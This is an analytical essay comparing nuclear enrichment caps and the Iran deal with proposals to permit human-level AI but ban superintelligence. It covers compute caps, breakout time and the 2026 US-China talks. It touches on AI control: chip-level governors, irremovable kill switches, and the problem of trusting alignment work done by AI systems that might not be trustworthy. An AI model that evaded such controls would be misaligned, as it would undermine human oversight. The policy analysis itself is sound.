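# Nuclear enrichment limits as a precedent for permitting human-level AI while banning superintelligence

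## Enriched uranium, human-level AI and the idea of a permitted level

An enrichment limit lets a country enrich uranium for civilian use but not to the level needed for weapons. The best-known example is the 2015 agreement with Iran, which capped the share of uranium-235 in the country's uranium at 3.67%. Some people who work on AI governance propose a similar rule for AI. Governments would allow systems with up to roughly the ability of skilled people but ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

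### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium has two main isotopes, or forms whose atoms differ in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this reaction steady, while in a bomb it grows until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. By convention, uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

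Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones gather nearer the middle. Two pipes then draw off one stream very slightly richer in uranium-235 and one very slightly poorer. The molecules differ in weight by less than 1%, so a single centrifuge enriches the uranium very little. Operators therefore connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, where each stage sends its richer stream forward and its poorer stream back.

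Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator feeds the enriched gas back through them, perhaps after rearranging some pipes. Going from reactor fuel to bomb material takes much less work than the percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Assuming for simplicity that the plant loses none of those seven, it has to remove 825 of the other atoms to reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, and only about 167 more to reach the 90% used in bombs.

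Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

Separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the total value of the feed. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 193 separative work units (SWU). The table breaks down that total.

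| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left from the original 1,000 | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | None |
| 4% | Power reactors | 175 | About two-thirds |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 35 | About nine-tenths |
| 90% | Weapons | 8 | All |

A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel, still in the form of gas, has already done two-thirds of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium. A purity limit prevents only the remaining third, so the delay it preserves is the time that third would take.

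The second route to a bomb uses plutonium. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over a few days, into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two. In a reprocessing plant, workers chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium. Like enrichment, reprocessing has a civilian purpose, because plutonium can go into new reactor fuel. Japan has built up a large stock of plutonium under a policy of reusing it this way. The United States used enriched uranium in the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima and plutonium in the one it dropped on Nagasaki. A cap on enrichment doesn't restrict plutonium production, which needs its own rules.

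### What the treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the basic law in this area. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons under Article II and accept safeguards under Article III. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV affirms these members' "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members, including the five, promise under Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament.

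The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on the purity of enriched uranium. A member without nuclear weapons may hold uranium at 20%, 60% or 90%, provided it declares the material, keeps it under safeguards and has a peaceful use for it. Germany built a research reactor near Munich that uses fuel enriched to about 93%. Governments disagree about whether Article IV even covers enrichment. Iran has always maintained that it does, while American governments have generally answered that the treaty contains no specific right to enrich. Because the treaty's own prohibition applies only to weapons, caps on purity come from separate agreements with particular countries, and AI proposals use one of these agreements as their precedent.

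A country can in this way come close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Specialists use the term latent capability for having the means to build a forbidden thing fairly quickly without having built it. A state with latent nuclear capability and no nuclear weapons is a threshold state, and Japan is the usual example. Such a state's breakout time is how long it would need to get from the permitted level to enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

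Breakout time depends on the size of the plant, the size of the stock and its purity. Suppose one bomb takes 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, and a country has centrifuges that can do 5,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would need almost a year to enrich enough for one bomb. It would need about four months if it already had about 600 kilograms of uranium at 4%, and about five weeks if it had some 115 kilograms at 20%. These figures leave out the time to rearrange the cascades, turn the gas into metal and build the weapon. A limit on purity without limits on stocks or centrifuges could leave very little warning.

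### Human-level AI, superintelligence and compute

Nothing on the AI side is as easy to define as the share of uranium-235. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, Aguirre (2025) objects that "human-level" is too vague to be useful because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. AI systems already beat people at some tasks and trail them at others. Aguirre prefers to define AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each at or above the level of the most capable humans.

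The choice of definition would matter a lot in a treaty. A system that outperforms every human chemist but does only chemistry is not AGI in Aguirre's sense, and neither is a broadly capable assistant that needs constant supervision. But both might count as human-level or better under a rule based on test scores.

A further difficulty is that there is more than one way to reach superintelligence. A system might be much better at thinking than any person. But Aguirre also describes superintelligent systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more information at once and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. On that view, they could supplant whole companies or nations. Someone with a lawful human-level system could gain some of these advantages without training a new model, by running it faster or running a great many copies together,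 and the result might count as superintelligence.

No instrument can measure a system's capability directly, so most proposals for a limit use computing power instead. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. For language models, it is commonly estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of data would thus need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks and places extra duties on its developer, but it does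 not forbid developers from exceeding the threshold.

A compute cap would be a legal ceiling on training compute, or on the speed at which a system computes once it is running. Aguirre wants hard caps of both kinds, the first to keep systems from becoming too powerful and the second to keep them from operating too quickly. He would enforce them through law and security features in the chips, and he thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to centrifuges, since the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. The comparison is weaker for the quantities being limited. The share of uranium-235 is the property that makes uranium usable in a bomb, but training compute is only one ingredient of capability, and a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

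Under the proposal, states would agree to permit the development and use of AI up to about human level, so that people could have most of the economic and scientific benefits, much as Article IV preserves civilian nuclear power. They would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. They would define the limit in terms an inspector can check, chiefly compute caps, perhaps along with tests of what a system can do. They would also set the permitted level well below the forbidden one. The proposal depends on this gap taking a violator long enough to cross that other states could notice and respond, and that time is the counterpart of nuclear breakout time. Aguirre also invokes nuclear controls, but he does not support this version. He would stop development before AGI and allow only what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable as long as it does not combine all three properties.

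### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Any such line would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose presidents have discussed AI for some years. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as Lonergan recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments set up a new round of talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Berkowitz explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence in the sense used here.

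The White House announced the result late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text, which match closely except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". By Berkowitz's account, however, the White House said both sides had agreed to use "SI", Trump's term. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in or by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz also notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel.

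Trump had ruled out anything stronger beforehand. On 24 September he said of the subject, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Lonergan argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and includes no way to verify or enforce it. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps meant to make each rival's conduct clearer to the other and so prevent accidental conflict.

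The tone was warmer when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, states that Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Trump told Fox News the same day that both leaders supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules. Yet before the meeting he had told an audience of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence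 without defining it. The Xinhua report does not mention these guardrails, and News Made Clear found no specific new rules in the Chinese embassy's account.

The most concrete result is a pledge about how armies use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The pledge would not stop anyone from building a more capable system.

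American policy on computing power is moving away from a shared limit. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, the two governments have announced no limits on how capable an AI system may be or how much compute may be used to train one.

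There are three camps on whether such a limit could work. Supporters of a permitted level think human-level AI is tolerable as long as getting from there to the banned level would take some time. Others would stop well before human level and doubt that this margin would last. Critics of the comparison think uranium is the wrong model for software. The three camps disagree about how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, what inspectors could measure, whether a fixed limit keeps its meaning as technology improves, and why states that could cross a line choose not to.

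## The case for a permitted level with a margin of time below the ban

Supporters of a permitted level argue that governments unwilling to give up all advanced AI might still give up superintelligence if they could keep useful systems that people can control. Such a bargain needs a measurable limit, set far enough below the ban that moving from the permitted level to the banned one would take time.

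### Aguirre's compute caps

Aguirre has worked out in most detail how to count computation. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he points out that anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, while hardware is slow and costly to make. He writes that large amounts of computation are "like enriched uranium, a very scarce, expensive and hard ...". One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of chips that matter for AI.

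Aguirre's two caps would start at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a running system, and governments could adjust both. A cluster running at the per-second cap would reach the total cap in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. By his conversion, the cluster would contain about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip in common use when he wrote.

These limits are higher than the phrase "human level" might suggest. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an earlier version of the essay, thought that the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them might be about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. In 2025 he set the initial cap a hundred times higher, above any system then trained. Both figures matched or exceeded the training compute of the largest systems of their time,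 so they seem to reflect what companies had already built as much as any measurement of danger. The speed limit is looser still. He estimated in 2023 that a system like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does. The 2025 limit allows ten thousand times that, enough for a much larger model or for thousands of copies working together at human speed.

Aguirre's total includes compute used for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as the final training run. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), the total also includes the large model's training compute. Otherwise a developer could build a forbidden model, train a small one on its output and declare only the small one's compute.

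Aguirre thinks chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build restrictions into them. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A supervisor, the "governor", could license the chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until the governor renewed the licence. The governor could also cap the size of clusters by restricting which chips connect to each other, and could check a chip's location by timing its signed replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre would begin with an American pause and a register of large training runs. Later, an international agency modelled on the IAEA would oversee the limits and could lower them as methods improved.

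### What Aguirre still forbids

*Engineering the future*, the next chapter of the essay, describes what would remain lawful, including narrow systems that far outperform people at one job, "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, and "general systems at human but not superhuman level". The last of these comes close to a permitted human level, but the essay would still ban full AGI, which it defines as a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Systems strong in any two of the three would be allowed under increasingly strict rules.

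His enforcement scheme is less absolute than that wording. In the essay's appendices, Aguirre applies a flat ban only to systems that exceed one of the compute caps, and only an international agreement could lift it. For full AGI below the caps, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed within an authorised limit and that the system had a kill switch nobody could remove. Developers would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Aguirre hopes companies would respond by not building full AGI until they could make it controllable.

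Aguirre's definitions further narrow what would be allowed. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts, and as strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision "or can easily be made to". A passive, expert-level chatbot might count as full AGI if a user could turn it into an agent with a little extra software. So Aguirre supports the counting method and a large permitted zone, but only a restricted kind of human-level AI. He also thinks the step from broadly expert-level AI to highly superhuman AI is probably short, which would make a margin of time harder to rely on.

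### A line set by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before the American-Chinese talks, would base the limit entirely on this margin of time. Its author, who favours a pause in frontier AI development, took the method from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Regulators would first decide what counts as dangerous, then estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach that point from the best permitted systems. They would lower the permitted level until that time was long enough to catch a violator.

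The author defines danger as AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that people could use to carry out biological attacks. A model might meet neither condition and still exceed the permitted level, because models help researchers build their successors. A model that is 80% of the way to danger speeds up the remaining 20%, whereas half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium does not speed up the enrichment of the other half.

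The proposal asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years, mainly because estimates of it will be poor. If regulators aim for three years and get it badly wrong, they may still have one year, which the author considers about the least that slow institutions need. A similar error with a one-year target may leave them only four months. The author admits that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary.

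Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or by restricting chips. The author suggests that a pause that permitted models up to OpenAI's GPT-6 might leave about the same margin as one that permitted models only up to Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 but allowed twice as many chips. This trade-off could help supporters of human-level AI, because a treaty might permit quite capable systems if it left every developer with too little computing power to build the next generation quickly.

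The limit could also move down. If somebody leaked a 20% more efficient training method, the overseeing authority might withdraw the most capable permitted model and order the destruction of its weights (trained parameters). If somebody released an open-weight model above the line, nobody could recall it, so the authority would reduce the compute that any one organisation may hold.

In September 2026, the author thought developers were one to two years from AI that could fully improve itself. If so, the leading systems of the time already failed the test. The author's instinct was to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but the author conceded that a pause could permit GPT-6 if everyone accepted a shorter margin.

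Even destroying them might not be enough, because everyone would still have open-weight models, which the author estimates trailed the leading closed ones by six to eight months. Adding that lag to one or two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, assuming progress from the earlier starting point ran at the same pace as before. To be confident of even 24 months, governments would also need to restrict chips.

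The Iran deal's method therefore doesn't justify permitting human-level AI. Under that method, regulators would decide how much delay they need before anyone could reach the banned level, then set the permitted level low enough to provide it. That may be well below human level. AI that matched skilled people across most intellectual work would presumably match AI researchers too, and could do much of the work of building its successor. Supporters of permitting human-level AI have to show separately that the step from there to superintelligence would still take years, or that limits on compute could make it take that long.

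### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand

A treaty could try to define the permitted level in words. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and superintelligence as exceeding them "in most or all domains". But a system that far surpassed people in a third of all domains would not clearly fit either definition, and an inspector would have to decide what counts as a domain. Proposals that set the limit by compute instead differ widely in how much they allow.

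*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's essay.

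| Proposal | Training ban begins at | Licensing or monitoring begins at | Limit on running speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10²⁵ in the table as a strict limit. In the source paper, however, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the figure as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, and they expect regulators to revise any such number as training methods improve.

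Under the two highest caps, a licensed developer could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 120 times the lowest cap.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what a cap is meant to prevent. Aguirre's cap is mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and *A Narrow Path* aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, still targets superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so they need a lower cap.

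Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, and the proposals also differ in how they handle this uncertainty. Scher and colleagues set the limit low enough to leave room for error. Aguirre sets his high and relies on licensing and liability to deal with dangerous systems below it. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. His cap is therefore a poor guide to where human level lies, and he doesn't claim that it shows this.

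Differences in accounting explain a little more. Aguirre counts all the computation behind a model in one total, while Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The same project could therefore have different figures under the two schemes.

The right cap also depends on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Two people could therefore agree about which systems are dangerous and still propose very different caps, if one is planning for the next two years and the other for the next twenty. Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, to keep their own limit effective.

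A high cap does have the advantage of being easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden facilities become much harder to detect as the limit falls, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary commercial building. With a high cap, inspectors would only have to look for enormous training runs, at least until better methods allow smaller runs to exceed it.

### What people would gain from human-level AI

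A lower limit would leave more time, so the argument for permitting AI up to human level depends partly on the benefits of more capable systems. They could speed up medicine, energy research and much else, and people die when a cure is delayed. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre accepts that his own limits would delay some cures. But he thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because biologists and chemists with powerful tools could do most of what an artificial scientist would do. Humanity could also build more capable systems later, once it knew how to do so safely, but it might never be able to undo a premature decision to build them.

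This reasoning supports a lower limit just as well. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything bigger. If Webb was right, most of the economic benefit was available from systems well short of human level. Supporters of a higher limit need to identify benefits that weaker systems can't provide, or show that the delay would do serious harm.

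Safety research gives them a stronger argument. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that researchers make little progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) without capable systems to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, according to the essay, the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent its time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. A permitted level answers part of this objection to a pause, since researchers would still have powerful models to study. But GPT-3 was far below human level, so the example supports giving researchers capable systems but doesn't show that those systems must be as capable as people.

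Human-level AI would matter more if it could do safety research itself. Many copies could then work on alignment while the ban on superintelligence held, and governments would know much more by the time they had to decide whether to lift it. Aguirre describes a narrower version, in which AI helps engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI-powered proof software will extend it to much more complex programs and perhaps to AI itself. A narrow proof-writing system, which his rules would allow, might be enough for that.

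Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust the systems' work, or a way to get useful work from systems they didn't trust. An AI that could automate alignment research could probably also automate research into more powerful AI, so a treaty that permitted it would need rules about what it may work on as well as a cap on the compute used to train it.

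## The case for stopping well before human level

People who would stop AI development well before human level expect a limit set close to the dangerous level to fail. American officials and scientists made a similar argument about uranium in 1946, and critics of the Iran deal later revived it. Some writers on AI now argue that a pause would be harder to maintain at human level than today.

### The 1946 plan to keep enrichment out of national hands

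In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that drew up an American plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the consultants concluded unanimously that there was no prospect of security in a system where countries promised not to build bombs and international inspectors checked that they complied.

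The consultants' main technical objection was that peaceful work and bomb work involve many of the same steps. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, a method then in use, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and be unable to look for methods they had never heard of.

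The consultants gave even more weight to rivalry. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing a bomb and so have a reason to start a secret programme. So they proposed that an international authority should own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and generate some nuclear power.

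This would make violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out what the ore is for. If only the authority may mine it, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light".

The consultants' plan was close to a modern enrichment limit in its treatment of power reactors. The reactors it counted as safe would use "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb of any known design. Low-enriched uranium is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

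Twelve Manhattan Project scientists soon explained what would cause such a delay, in a statement that the Department of State (1946) released. A violator would need a separation plant to remove the added isotope. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But other countries shouldn't count on even one year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed.

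This is a serious problem for any permitted level that leaves enrichment in national hands. Most of the delay comes from not having an enrichment plant, and a country that makes its own reactor fuel already has one. In the earlier example, such a country could turn its stock of uranium enriched to 4% into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about four months.

Nobody tried the plan. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union vetoed it. Countries went on to build their own enrichment plants, several of them without the result the consultants feared. In *Inflection Point*, a paper on the Iran talks, Kahl (2013) noted that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could all enrich uranium and still complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

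### Zero enrichment for Iran

Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in 2002. Four years later, the International Crisis Group suggested letting Iran run a pilot plant with fewer than 500 centrifuges while inspectors resolved their doubts about its programme. George Perkovich's *Premature Capitulation* (2006) opposed the idea. He argued that a small plant would be enough for Iranian engineers to master the technology, which he considered the major hurdle to a bomb. It would also give Iran an innocent explanation for anything suspicious, which is the "red light" argument of 1946 applied to a single country. If spies caught Iran buying centrifuge parts, Iran could say they were for the legal plant, whereas under a complete ban the same purchase would prove a violation.

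The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, and critics of that deal want any new one to ban enrichment entirely. Andrea Stricker makes their case in *Any Iranian Enrichment Gives Tehran a Path to Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. She quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said the level hardly matters because a country that can reach 3.67% needs only a few weeks to go higher. She also argues that Iran doesn't need enrichment for its power supply. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power plant, and about 23 countries have nuclear energy programmes without making their own fuel.

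Stricker cites an estimate that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium within a month, but it assumes that Iran keeps its 2025 stock of low-enriched uranium and more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges. The 2015 deal had limited it to about 5,000 older ones. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Avoiding the Seven Deadly Sins of a Bad Iran Nuclear Deal* (2025) objects that enriching uranium to 3.67% is already two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is true for any number of centrifuges.

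Some critics would ban research as well. In the Washington Institute's *A "Good Deal" with Iran?*, Zohar Palti, a former head of intelligence at Israel's Mossad, proposes forbidding experimental cascades and even computer simulations of enrichment, including at universities, for at least fifty years. He would accept a low enrichment cap if zero enrichment proved unattainable, and he concedes that he is describing what would be sufficient, not what Iran is likely to accept.

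The main objection to zero enrichment is that Iran refused it. In August 2005 the European Union offered Iran nuclear and economic cooperation if it stopped enriching. Iran turned the offer down because the offer did not recognise a right to enrich, according to the Washington Institute. The British diplomat Peter Jenkins, in Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012), recalled that the Europeans had mistaken Iran's position for an opening bid. Britain would not let Iran keep even 20 centrifuges for research.

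That same year Iran proposed a cap of 164 centrifuges, a single cascade. According to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), the American demand for zero enrichment seems to have contributed to Washington's rejection of the offer. By May 2025 Iran had 125 cascades. But Iran might not have kept to the cap. Perkovich wrote in 2006 that Iran's chief negotiator had described a strategy of suspending only the work it was not yet ready to do.

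Perkovich later changed his mind about what was achievable. In *Demanding Zero Enrichment From Iran Makes Zero Sense* (2014), he pointed out that Iran had lost more than $100 billion to sanctions and endured a cyberattack and the assassination of scientists to protect its programme. He saw no reason to think that more pressure would work. The Arms Control Association says President Obama's acceptance of some enrichment played a critical role in the talks that led to the 2015 deal. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) argues that the "token enrichment" negotiators allowed in 2013 gave Iran permanent leverage.

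The deal has since collapsed, and the United States and Israel have bombed Iran, but Iran's position has not changed. During a ceasefire in June 2026, it insisted on its right to enrich under any agreement, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* (2026). In December, its mission in Vienna repeated that no binding treaty caps enrichment, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

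Kahl granted that zero enrichment would be safer and easier to verify than a limit, other things being equal. The United States is reportedly seeking a 20-year ban, but *What Would Make a New Iran Deal Better than the Last One?*, from the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, warns that Iran would keep its skills and perhaps its centrifuges. Even under a complete ban, inspectors would have to watch the centrifuges, the factories that make them and the uranium mines.

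### Why pausing AI might get harder

Some opponents of a human-level limit for AI object mainly to its timing. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth a lot of money, so companies would lobby hardest against a pause just when supporters of the limit want it to begin.

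His next reason is that AI could make a ban harder to enforce. He expects AI to speed up research into more powerful AI even more than it speeds up safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. If research that once took a team of PhDs needed only one person in a garage with the latest model, inspectors would find it much harder to detect. Perkovich's point about innocent explanations would apply too, because a company permitted to run human-level AI would have a lawful reason to own large numbers of chips.

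Dickens also expects that cheap, fast and endlessly copyable labour would change society in ways nobody can foresee, so he thinks it risky to plan on carrying out a complicated international agreement afterwards. He doubts that a careful company would stop on its own at the last moment and use its lead for safety work. Stopping would certainly cost it money and might just let a competitor cause the disaster, while the risk from continuing would be uncertain.

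Dickens gives one important reason why waiting could make a pause easier. The public already dislikes AI, and people who lost their jobs to it would dislike it much more. Their anger might outweigh the industry's money, and he hopes it will. He also concedes that winning political support and writing the rules could take so long that a pause "as soon as possible" would not come until AI reached human level anyway.

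Dickens was adding to an earlier post by Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) answers people who want to pause later. Some of them want the best possible AI for safety research during the pause. She replies that governments can't stop development at a moment's notice, so waiting for the last safe moment probably means missing it. Others fear that pausing early would use up a limited willingness to pause. She thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, because governments would have built the machinery for pausing and people would have seen that it could be done.

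Some people worry that the public would turn against AI safety if a pause seemed unnecessary. Grace answers that people already dislike AI but feel powerless, and that seeing institutions control it would encourage them. Others say that current models aren't dangerous. Grace thinks some may be already, and that by the time everyone was sure, it would be very late to begin.

Readers challenged her claim about practice. One said that pandemic lockdowns taught governments a lot but also left many people opposed to lockdowns. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, because a pause by one country could let China catch up and could discredit the idea of pausing. A third thought the US government could quickly halt the largest American laboratories after a frightening incident and settle the details later. But that would not stop Chinese laboratories,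 and negotiating with China would take longer.

Neither Dickens nor Grace has evidence about whether profit or public anger would grow faster. The argument about hidden research is more robust because it doesn't depend on politics. If AI lets fewer people with less equipment do banned research, a higher limit is harder to enforce even if every government supports it.

### A ban on training below the leading models of 2025

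Scher and colleagues turned this position into a draft treaty, which has the lowest cap in the earlier comparison. For a training run between the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could grant exceptions, even above the ban, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

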